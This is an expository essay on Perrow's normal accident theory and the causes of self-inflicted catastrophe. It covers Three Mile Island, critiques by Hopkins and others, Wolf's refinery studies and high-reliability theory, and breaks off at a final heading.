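# Normal accidents and organizational failure as a third root cause of catastrophe

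## Three possible causes of self-inflicted disaster

A self-inflicted catastrophe is a large disaster that people cause by their own activities without any of them intending it. Examples include a reactor meltdown and mass poisoning by an ordinary consumer product. The term excludes asteroid strikes, which people don't cause, and terrorist attacks, which the attackers intend. The boundary with natural disasters is not sharp, and disaster researchers have a saying that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to the field for forecasters, explains that natural hazards threaten people only through weaknesses in their societies, such as badly built houses in an earthquake zone.

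Most explanations attribute such catastrophes to ignorance or incentives. Either the people who could have prevented the disaster did not know enough, or they profited from the risk and let it continue. Since the 1980s, some sociologists and political scientists have proposed a third cause: the way a technical system and the organization around it fit together, which can lead to disaster even when the people involved are informed and well-meaning. Scholars dispute whether this is a separate cause or reduces to ignorance or incentives. The answer affects what a society should do about its most dangerous technologies.

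### Root causes

Investigators try to look past the event that triggered an accident. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) uses a blown fuse to show why. The lights go out because a fuse blew, and the fuse blew because a wire shorted. An electrician can replace the fuse and repair the wire. But if the wire shorted because nobody had budgeted for maintenance, other wires will short too. The missing budget is the root cause, and the blown fuse is what NASA calls the proximate cause.

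Safety professionals have not settled on a definition of "root cause". Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, agrees that no universal one exists, according to NEBOSH's *Confirmation of incident definitions* (2025), a notice from a British examining body for workplace safety. The US Department of Energy's one-line entry *Root Causes* defines them as causes that, if corrected, will keep the accident from recurring. NASA defines them as factors whose removal would have prevented the outcome. It makes sense to require both, so a root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the disaster and would prevent others like it. The second requirement excludes many conditions, such as an unlucky wind, whose removal might have averted one disaster without making the next less likely.

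NASA also has its investigators keep asking "why" until they reach organizational factors or run out of data. Investigators who follow that rule will usually end at the organization, so official reports that end there are only limited evidence that the organization was the root cause. NASA's examples of organizational factors include budgets and management decisions, and a budget may be thin simply because somebody gained by saving money.

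### The counterfactual test

To check a suspected cause, NASA has investigators ask whether correcting it would have prevented the outcome. The same check works for broader explanations, with two questions:

- Would the disaster have happened if the people able to stop it had known the relevant facts?
- Would it have happened if they had gained nothing from the risk?

A disaster has an ignorance explanation if the people who could have prevented it lacked knowledge they needed, and having that knowledge would have prevented it. It has an incentive explanation if those people gained by running the risk or stood to lose by acting, and removing that incentive would have prevented it. Some disasters have both explanations because neither cause would have produced them alone.

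Sometimes ignorance and incentives are both present, and either would have been enough to cause the disaster. Suppose a plant manager does not know that a valve has corroded, but would have kept the plant running to meet a delivery date even after reading the inspection report. Telling the manager about the valve would not prevent the disaster, and neither would moving the delivery date, because the manager still would not know about the valve. Testing each cause separately would therefore wrongly rule out both. One also has to ask whether informed people with nothing to gain would have had the disaster anyway. There can be a further cause only if they would have, and even then it could be incompetence or bad luck.

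Whether an accident counts as a case of ignorance depends on which facts are considered relevant. Afterwards, somebody can nearly always name a piece of information that would have prevented it, so if hindsight counts, nearly every accident is a case of ignorance. It is more useful to count only facts that somebody knew beforehand or could have found with reasonable effort. This definition somewhat favours the structural explanation, and a critic may reject it.

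Nobody can rerun history, so the answers are judgements. The sociologist Charles Perrow describes a common mistake in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. Investigators find conditions A and B at the scene and blame them, without checking the plants that had A and B but no accident. They therefore miss condition C, which made the difference.

### Ignorance: oxygen and premature babies

In the 1940s, hospitals began to use incubators that could give premature babies high levels of oxygen for long periods. More of the babies survived, but some went blind because scar tissue formed behind the lenses of their eyes. By the 1950s this disease, now known as retinopathy of prematurity, was the leading cause of blindness in preschool children, according to *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn*. Doctors did not know why it happened. They believed that oxygen was always beneficial and had no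 reliable way to measure a baby's exposure, according to *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the disease and its treatment. Some gave oxygen at concentrations above 70 percent for weeks, compared with about 21 percent in ordinary air.

Doctors in the National Cooperative Study then randomly assigned babies under 1,500 grams to routine oxygen (more than 50 percent for 28 days) or a reduced amount. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype* reports that death rates were close, at 22 and 21 percent, but that the reduced amount halved the rate of the blinding disease. After hospitals restricted oxygen, the disease nearly disappeared, according to *Retinopathy of Prematurity in the 21st Century*.

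The blindness caused by giving babies too much oxygen is an unusually clear case of a disaster caused by ignorance. Doctors cut the oxygen once they learned of the danger. They had been giving it to keep the babies alive, so taking away a private gain would have changed nothing. But they did not yet know how much oxygen was too little, and a later researcher, Cross, estimated that restricting it caused 16 deaths for every case of blindness it prevented.

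### Incentives: leaded petrol

From the early 1920s General Motors and its subsidiaries promoted tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that reduces engine knock. On 21 April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned an audience of safety engineers that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He also asked whether the government would follow scientific experts or let commercial interests put profit above everything else. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech at length.

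The oil and lead industries held off US government limits on the lead additive in gasoline for 50 years, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. When workers who made the additive fell ill and died, the lead industry blamed them for working carelessly. It was also the main funder of research on the health effects of lead. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive lowered the intelligence and disordered the behaviour of millions of children, and caused premature deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults.

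Incentives seem to explain the case of leaded petrol better than ignorance does, though they do not explain all of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists lead in petrol among products that people thought safe until the damage came to light, which would make it a case of ignorance. That is partly right, since nobody in 1925 had measured what decades of exhaust would do to children. But Henderson's warning was public, and high-compression engines could have run on higher-octane petrol without lead. Companies would also have had little reason to defend the additive for half a century if they had made no money from it.

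### Structure

In a structural explanation, the disaster happens because of how parts, people and authority are connected, even though the people are competent and mean well. In some systems, the parts affect one another in hidden ways and a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in, so a few small failures can combine into a large one that nobody anticipated. Perrow called this a normal accident.

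Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked for help with its inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Investigators routinely blamed either the machine or its operator, but Perrow read the reports and concluded that the problem went deeper than either. He published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He used "normal" to mean that such accidents are built into certain systems, however rarely they occur, and compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

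In the purest case, as Perrow describes it, there is no pressure to deliver output, and no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong. The counterfactual test is meant to identify such accidents, which careful people with nothing to gain would still have had. Real accidents may not fit this description.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the idea to American nuclear weapons. Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) draws on formerly classified archives to document what its publisher, Princeton University Press, calls "close calls" to disaster. According to Perrow, Sagan also added to the theory the limits on how much people in an organization can take in and the competing interests of the groups inside it. These additions make the theory more realistic, but they make it harder to say that structure is a separate cause, because limits on what people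 can take in look a good deal like ignorance, and group interests are incentives.

The word "structural" causes some confusion in writing on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for competitive races between companies or states, which count as incentives in the sense used above. Their closest category to Perrow's idea is organizational risks, which are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them. They say these accidents happen even when competitive pressure is low.

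Most disasters have several causes. NASA expects its investigators to find more than one root cause. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report on what computer security can learn from aviation, finds that a plane crash never has one root cause, only a series of contributing factors, because aviation engineers have removed the single points of failure. Cooke makes a similar point with an invented example in which climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation drive a group of terrorists to release engineered pathogens, governments respond badly, and humanity dies out. Cooke asks whether that was "extinction from synthetic biology".

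Perrow's theory also allows for mixed causes. Pressure to produce makes small failures more common, which gives them more chances to interact. Nearly all disasters have some structural element, so finding one in a particular disaster would prove little. Structure is a separate root cause only if it sometimes explains part of a disaster that ignorance and incentives do not.

### Why the diagnosis matters

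If ignorance is the root cause, the remedy is to learn more through research, testing and forecasting. If the cause is incentives, better information will not help much, because the people in charge already have it. Law and liability can make the risk unprofitable, and treaties can partly serve the same purpose between rival states. Plans for reducing global risk often rely on these two remedies. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), for example, recommends AI tools that help people anticipate new dangers, which address ignorance, and tools that help rival groups cooperate, which mostly address incentives.

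Perrow proposes more drastic remedies. A system that is prone to normal accidents and could kill hundreds of people at once should be scaled back, redesigned so that its parts interact less and failures spread more slowly, or abandoned. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because no amount of human effort can make them safe. The closing passage of *Normal Accidents* also recommends regulation for some systems, despite its imperfections. But a regulator who requires only better training or more safeguards on the same design does not remove a structural cause.

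The owners of a dangerous plant have an interest in how its accidents are explained. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow ranked types of accident by how well they suit the people in charge. Owners most like to call an accident "unique", as when a giant earthquake brings down a building, because then nobody is liable. Failing that, they call it "discrete", meaning that one part or one person failed and a repair or a training course will fix the problem. They avoid saying that they had calculated the risk, since that invites lawsuits. Calling it a normal accident would mean admitting that another will happen.

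The diagnosis also matters for the time of perils hypothesis. *Charting the precipice*, from Rethink Priorities, describes this as the view that the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. People who hope for this often expect greater knowledge and better cooperation to lower the risk. These changes would address ignorance and incentives, but might leave a structural risk in place.

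A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. If the risk of such a catastrophe is a constant *r* per century, the chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 2 percent a century, humanity has about a 13 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries. Suppose that research and treaties remove three quarters of the risk and leave half a percent that comes from the structure of dangerous systems. The chance of lasting 100 centuries rises to about 61 percent, but the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is still below 1 percent. For lasting safety, the remaining risk has to keep falling too. Better foresight alone would not reduce it, because that would require redesigning the systems behind it or doing without them.

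The argument applies only to systems whose failure could end civilization, and there may be few of them. Perrow stresses how hard it is to have even a local catastrophe, since a toxic release kills thousands only if the wind is unfavourable, many people live nearby and they get no warning. A large nuclear arsenal might end civilization but a chemical plant cannot, whatever its design, so Sagan's evidence on nuclear weapons matters more to the long-run argument than most of the industrial cases do.

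## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which its parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it.

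Perrow's argument starts from the fact that any system can have faults in its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms, which handle most single failures. These safeguards work less well against several failures at once, because complexity keeps the operators from seeing what is happening and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out.

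### The two properties

In *Normal Accidents*, as quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*, complex interactions are those in which one part affects others "outside the normal production sequence". Perrow calls a system linear if its parts affect one another mostly in the expected order. The encyclopedia article lists eight features of complex systems:

- Proximity: parts stand close together, so a leak or fire in one can reach another.
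- Common-mode connections: several parts depend on the same component and lose it together.
- Interconnected subsystems: operators cannot easily cut off one section from the rest.
- Limited substitutions: few other people, parts or materials will do the job.
- Feedback loops: a later step affects an earlier one.
- Multiple and interacting controls: adjusting one thing changes others.
- Indirect information: operators infer the state of the system from instruments because they cannot see it.
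- Limited understanding: nobody fully grasps the process itself.

A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier or later one. This saves fuel, but a fault in one step can then cause trouble in a distant part of the plant. By contrast, a breakdown in the middle of an assembly line does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. New technology is not always more complex than old. Perrow considers the jet engine more linear than the piston engine.

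The book defines tight coupling as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and the only buffers, backups and substitutes are the ones designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order of the work or make do with whatever is at hand.

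Perrow did not separate the two properties at first. The 1981 article on Three Mile Island describes systems whose parts are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if these were the same thing. The distinction matters because each property can exist without the other, and Perrow sorts systems into four groups on that basis. This chart has one example of each:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
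|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure even if they cannot stop it, but they cannot keep it from spreading to other parts. A university is full of unexpected interactions, many of them welcome, but it has plenty of slack. Another teacher can cover for one who is ill, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. An assembly line is easy to understand and easy to stop. Perrow groups nuclear plants with aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear weapons as systems that are neither.

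A system can move from one group to another. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could enforce separation rules and keep aircraft in narrow lanes. Perrow writes that almost all systems that started out both complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants may do the same. The theory therefore implies that accidents are inevitable with a given design, which is a weaker claim than that they are inevitable with a given technology.

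### Normal accidents and component failure accidents

In a component failure accident, a part fails and the consequences follow a foreseeable path. These accidents are far more common than normal accidents, and Perrow regards them as preventable. They are typical of mining, manufacturing and dams, but they also happen in complex systems, including nuclear plants.

An accident's type does not depend on its size or on the number of initial faults. Perrow classes the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, as an avoidable accident caused by large mistakes, while many normal accidents do little damage. A normal accident can begin with a single fault, as long as that fault leads to further events that nobody anticipated.

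Perrow does not use "normal" to mean frequent, but his view of how often such accidents happen has changed. In the 1981 article, he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare". He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years (some 400 years of combined reactor operation). In the later encyclopedia article, he says only that a normal accident may be quite rare for a given system.

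The theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a long period without one is compatible with it. When the book came out in 1984, Perrow could reasonably answer that the industry had too little experience with large reactors to establish a rate. By the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of them were with reactors as large as the one there, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of *Normal Accidents* for a physics course. Perrow's answer becomes weaker with every further decade of operation, because the industry gains more experience.

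### Three Mile Island

The accident that led Perrow to the theory began early on 28 March 1979, in the plant's second reactor. The plant had two loops of water. In the primary loop, water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor core. That heat boiled the water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally half full of water and half full of steam, cushioned the primary loop against shocks. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve let some coolant out.

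Four things went wrong within 13 seconds, according to Ohio University:

1. The main pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. The turbine shut down and no longer drew heat from the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves blocked the water. Maintenance workers had shut them two days earlier and left them shut. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the problem.
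3. Pressure rose in the primary loop, so the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure fell again the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.
4. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

A reactor core needs cooling long after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay and give off heat. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of water, about a third of the coolant.

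High-pressure pumps began to inject the cold water the reactor needed, but the operators saw contradictory readings. The pressure was low, as it would be if the reactor were losing water. But the water level in the pressurizer was high and rising, which suggested that the system had too much. No instrument measured the water level in the core. As the pressure fell, some of the water in the core had turned to steam and pushed other water into the pressurizer, which was filling up while the reactor was running dry.

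Training had taught the operators to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, which they called "going solid". A full pressurizer has no cushion of steam, so a shock wave could break the pipes. They therefore cut water injection to about half. This would have been sensible if the system had been too full, but it was losing coolant, and the cut made the shortage worse. Steam in the water then threatened to damage the main coolant pumps, so the operators shut them down, and even less water flowed past the hot fuel. *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle*, an American Nuclear Society article, also says that the operators did exactly what their training required.

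The operators found other explanations for the signs of the leak. About 32 minutes into the accident, water leaving the core was hotter than the instruments' 700°F limit, and the operators assumed the instruments had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. After pumps had been removing water from the reactor building floor for nearly half an hour, the operators switched them off without asking where the water was coming from.

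These mistakes look worse now than they did in the control room. Perrow points out that some instruments really were faulty. The relief valve had also been leaking for weeks, so the usual check on its drain pipe was unreliable. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence them, and the computer's printed record fell as much as an hour and a half behind events.

About two hours into the accident, somebody who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. Otherwise, according to Perrow, the whole core could have melted. More than half of it did. The hot metal around the fuel also reacted with water and released hydrogen, which exploded inside the containment building about ten hours after the accident began. The explosion reached half the pressure the building could withstand.

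Perrow concluded, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. The President's Commission mainly blamed the operators, but the Essex Corporation, a consultancy working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), blamed the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. The consultants' report supports Perrow's defence of the operators, but a company could correct most of the faults it names without abandoning the reactor.

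The accident fits the theory well in some respects. The misleading light is a clear example of indirect information. The coupling was also unusually tight, because the plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two designs by other manufacturers.

Three Mile Island was not a pure normal accident, in which nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Perrow writes that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claims that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but the events there cannot confirm this because nobody tested it.

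### Who should be in charge

It is also hard to decide who should have authority in a system with both properties. Tight coupling requires central command, because the process is fast, its steps are fixed, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But operators also need local discretion when the system is complex, because only those closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures.

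Three of the four groups on Perrow's chart do not need centralized and decentralized authority at the same time. The managers of a dam can give central orders, a university can leave decisions to its departments, and an assembly line can work either way. A nuclear plant needs both at once, and Perrow thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organization to have both. Most of the risky systems Perrow studied were too centralized, because designers and managers prefer to keep power at the top. But Perrow also found that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages.

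The rule against letting the pressurizer fill up shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. This central instruction was wrong for this accident. Afterwards Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, told the plants using its equipment to keep injecting water. A few months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous too, so the experts went back to something closer to the old ones. Leaving the choice to the operators would not necessarily have been better because, as one member of the President's Commission noted, they had to decide whether to cut back the water before they could know that doing so was wrong.

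Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign the plants and accept the loss of efficiency. American power companies had adopted a compact reactor design from the navy and enlarged it to save money. Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving, but much less efficient. Operators with only two minutes to respond must either follow a rule or guess. A slower reactor would ease this dilemma, because with half an hour they could ask for advice.

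### Was the accident preventable?

In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and that management failures readily explain it. Hopkins favours a theory that traces major accidents to such failures, especially failures to pass on information, and says that it applies to a wide variety of disasters. Perrow's theory seems to apply to few accidents, so losing Three Mile Island, its standard example, would seriously weaken it.

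The events of the previous 18 months lend Hopkins a good deal of support. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had the same kind of reactor as Three Mile Island, also lost its feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. For the first 20 minutes, the plant and its operators responded almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later would, according to ANS's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. Then Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor and the author of that account, realized what was happening, and the crew stopped the leak before it damaged the core.

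Kelley, an engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and warned colleagues that the operators had cut back the injection of water too soon. Kelley's superior, Dunn, then tried to have the company warn every plant with the same equipment. According to Perrow, the memo moved slowly to the customer services division, where a manager, Karrasch, recalled passing it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later a colleague asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, and Karrasch replied offhandedly that there was no problem. The colleague could not tell which problem Karrasch meant. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

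Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had worked out how such an accident could unfold. He predicted in a report that operators would see the pressurizer filling with water, fear that it would fill completely, and cut back the water that the core needed. The NRC received the report in November 1977 and did not share it. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters. The same type of relief valve had also failed at least 11 times at other plants.

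Perrow told most of this story in 1981, twenty years before Hopkins's article, and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that warnings of a normal accident stand out only after it happens. American power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the NRC had no reasonable way to analyse them. Karrasch's office was busy with new safety requirements that seemed more urgent. Some of the company's own experts believed Dunn's advice could cause the pressurizer to go solid, and the trouble with the later instructions suggests this was a real concern.

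Perrow also thought that "loose coupling muffles warnings", because each nuclear plant was tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to the rest of the industry. But if every plant, manufacturer and laboratory immediately passed every problem on to all the others, he thought the important messages would be lost among the rest.

A critic could answer that engineers can look for dangerous combinations in advance. Hopkins, who studied an accident at the Longford gas plant in Australia, described hazard and operability analysis, in which engineers systematically imagine everything that might go wrong in a plant. The plant's owners had done this for some risks but not for others, according to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019). Perrow's objection is that the number of possible combinations is nearly limitless. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand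 valves. Even 1,000 valves can form 499,500 different pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and valves are only one kind of part. But engineers only have to find the dangerous combinations, not examine every one, and Michelson had found the one that occurred at Three Mile Island.

Perrow defends the operators well, but his defense of their suppliers and regulators is weaker. Kelley and Dunn understood the danger before the accident and had a specific warning ready to send. If it had reached Three Mile Island, the operators might well have kept the water running, so the accident was probably preventable, as Hopkins says. But a warning about this valve and this pressurizer would have done little to prevent a different combination of failures, so Hopkins's point does not show that the missing warning was the root cause.

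Part of the disagreement comes from the requirement that nobody anticipated how the failures would interact. If "nobody" includes engineers elsewhere in the industry, Three Mile Island does not qualify, because Michelson had anticipated it. If it means only the people who had to respond, the accident does qualify, but so do many others in which a well-known danger surprised a poorly informed crew.

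Davis-Besse also provides some evidence for Perrow's claim that coupling matters. The two plants had similar equipment and the same initial failures, and their crews made the same mistake. But Davis-Besse was running at only about nine percent of its capacity, so there was less heat to remove and the crew had more time to recover. The difference in outcome is roughly what the theory predicts, although two plants are not a controlled experiment and Derivan may simply have been quicker to see the problem.

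### Measuring complexity and coupling

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins also objects to the theory as a whole, arguing that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. Hopkins adds that attempts to expand it with ideas about group interests and power replace the theory instead of improving it, and that it is of little use for policy. Perrow would accept that the category is small, having written that normal accidents are rare and component failure accidents much more common. On policy, Perrow could point to the recommendation to redesign or abandon the most dangerous systems, but identifying those systems requires well-defined concepts.

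Perrow arranged the systems on the chart by judgement and gave no scale for either property. The geographer Robert Kates complained in a 1986 review that this made the examples seem "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective". The reasoning can also become circular. If analysts call a system complex because it has had a baffling accident, they cannot then use its complexity to explain the accident.

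Frederick Wolf made the first serious attempt to solve this problem, in a study of 36 American oil refineries between 1992 and 1997. The most detailed summary is by Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes connected by pipes. At certain points, called nodes, operators monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. The index of complexity is the largest number of states that the whole refinery could be in:

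*C* = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ *Q*ᵢⱼₖ

Here *Q*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of quantity *k* at node *j* of process *i*, and ∏ means that all these numbers are multiplied together. Suppose a very small plant has two processes with three nodes each. Operators monitor two quantities at each node, and each quantity can be low, normal or high. The index is then 3¹², or 531,441. Adding one node raises it to nearly 4.8 million.

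Wolf judged coupling by the type of manufacturing process. Continuous processes counted as tightly coupled because they run in a fixed order with little slack, while batch and semi-continuous processes counted as looser. As Perrow's theory predicts, the refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. Sammarco notes that the index works only for refineries and that the measure of coupling is crude, since it depends on the general type of process.

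Wolf's result is evidence that complex, tightly coupled refineries are more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for Perrow's explanation of why. Wolf's index counts all the states a refinery could be in, whether or not its parts affect one another in hidden ways. A large but simple plant would therefore get a high score, and it would also have more pipes and valves that could leak. A higher number of accidents also does not show that more failures were interacting, because one corroded pipe can cause a release or a fire.

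Other tests are scarce. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), published 17 years after *Normal Accidents*, reported that there had been very few. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, knew of only one earlier attempt, Wolf's, to turn Perrow's concepts into measurements.

Sammarco tested whether people find complex systems harder to understand. Thirty-two volunteers each operated a simpler and a more complex version of a computer-simulated lighting system. Sammarco drew the system as a network of dependencies and calculated 15 measures of its complexity. One is the number of independent paths through the network, which is one for a simple chain and may be five for a branching network. Five of the 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable and usable the volunteers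 found the system, and the volunteers rated the more complex version lower on all three. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses operators, but the experiment did not involve accidents.

Wolf's later study of 70 refineries, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), complicates the picture by reporting that accidental releases were related to the resources a refinery had available, a result significant at the 0.01 level. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which covers a sample of the same size over the same years, reports the same relationship after controlling for complexity and coupling. It reports no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, safety and the environment.

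In Wolf's interpretation, tight coupling can result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery with few spare staff or parts has less slack than an otherwise identical one with more money. The reactor at Three Mile Island gives this view some support. According to Perrow, its tightly coupled design was commercially advantageous because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox gave up that advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

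## High-reliability theory and Sagan's test of it on US nuclear forces

Wolf's results suggest that managers can make a refinery more dangerous by cutting its budget, so perhaps they can also make a dangerous system safe. High-reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-led organizations can run hazardous technology almost without serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to develop it in the mid-1980s. They had concluded from existing research, much as Perrow had, that organizations with the most demanding technologies were bound to fail sooner or later. But some of these organizations were doing far better than that, and the group wanted to know how, according to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011).

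If good management can prevent accidents even in complex, tightly coupled systems, then an accident in such a system is a sign of poor management rather than a consequence of the system's structure, and nobody needs to abandon the system.

### The Berkeley fieldwork

The group's founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist; Karlene Roberts, of the Berkeley business school; and Paul Schulman, who taught public administration at Mills College. They chose to study organizations that seemed to meet or exceed what society expected of them: the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flying on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

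Three senior researchers followed the carriers for three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong. The Berkeley group also used documents, but spent much of its time watching people on ordinary days.

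Sagan, who ended up doubting the theory, stated it fairly in *The Limits of Safety*. As quoted in *High reliability organizations*, he wrote that its supporters do not naively believe in perfectly rational people. They believe that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". Four conditions are supposed to make this possible:

- Safety as an agreed priority: leaders put safety and performance first, and everyone in the organization accepts this.
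- Redundancy: both equipment and people have backups. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land.
- Decentralized authority within a strong culture: people close to a problem can act on it at once. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.
- Learning: people study accidents and near misses, and use simulations and stories to prepare for disasters they cannot afford to learn from directly.

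Decentralized authority within a strong culture is one answer to Perrow's dilemma of how to combine central command with local discretion. On the carriers, sailors all trained under a clear chain of command to respond to a crisis in the same way, so they could act on their own and still do roughly what their commanders wanted.

### Were these systems complex and tightly coupled?

The best-known objection comes from a group led by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley group had mostly studied systems that Perrow's theory does not consider especially dangerous. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors that hardly interact. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them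 elsewhere. High-reliability organizations also have, as La Porte and a colleague wrote, "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", whereas nobody fully understands Perrow's complex systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that the good safety records of such systems seem to support Perrow.

The organizations also had the advantage of stability. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75. They also had few goals that competed with safety. In peacetime a carrier's crew is mainly there to practise, so it can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. A chemical company has less freedom to stop work because it has to sell chemicals, as does a carrier in wartime because it has to fight.

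Leveson and colleagues also point out that a sailor on a carrier can stop a landing but cannot order one, and stopping is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from another runway, and such near misses have happened. Local discretion was safe on the carriers largely because the coupling was loose, so the carriers do not show how to resolve Perrow's dilemma in a nuclear plant.

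The group's choice of cases is another weakness. Bourrier, who is sympathetic to the group, says that it decided in advance which organizations were highly reliable and never meant to test a large sample. Perrow accused accident investigators of a similar mistake. Without a comparison group of organizations that met the four conditions and had accidents anyway, nobody can say that the conditions produced the good records.

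Roberts proposed a test that counts an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any surviving organization would pass, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They prefer accident rates for a given activity, and say the rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

Leveson and colleagues accept one clear success, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines from flooding. In 45 years no submarine in the programme had been lost because its hull failed. But SUBSAFE's aim is narrow and almost never conflicts with the navy's other goals, because a flooded submarine can't carry out any mission.

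### The defenders' answer

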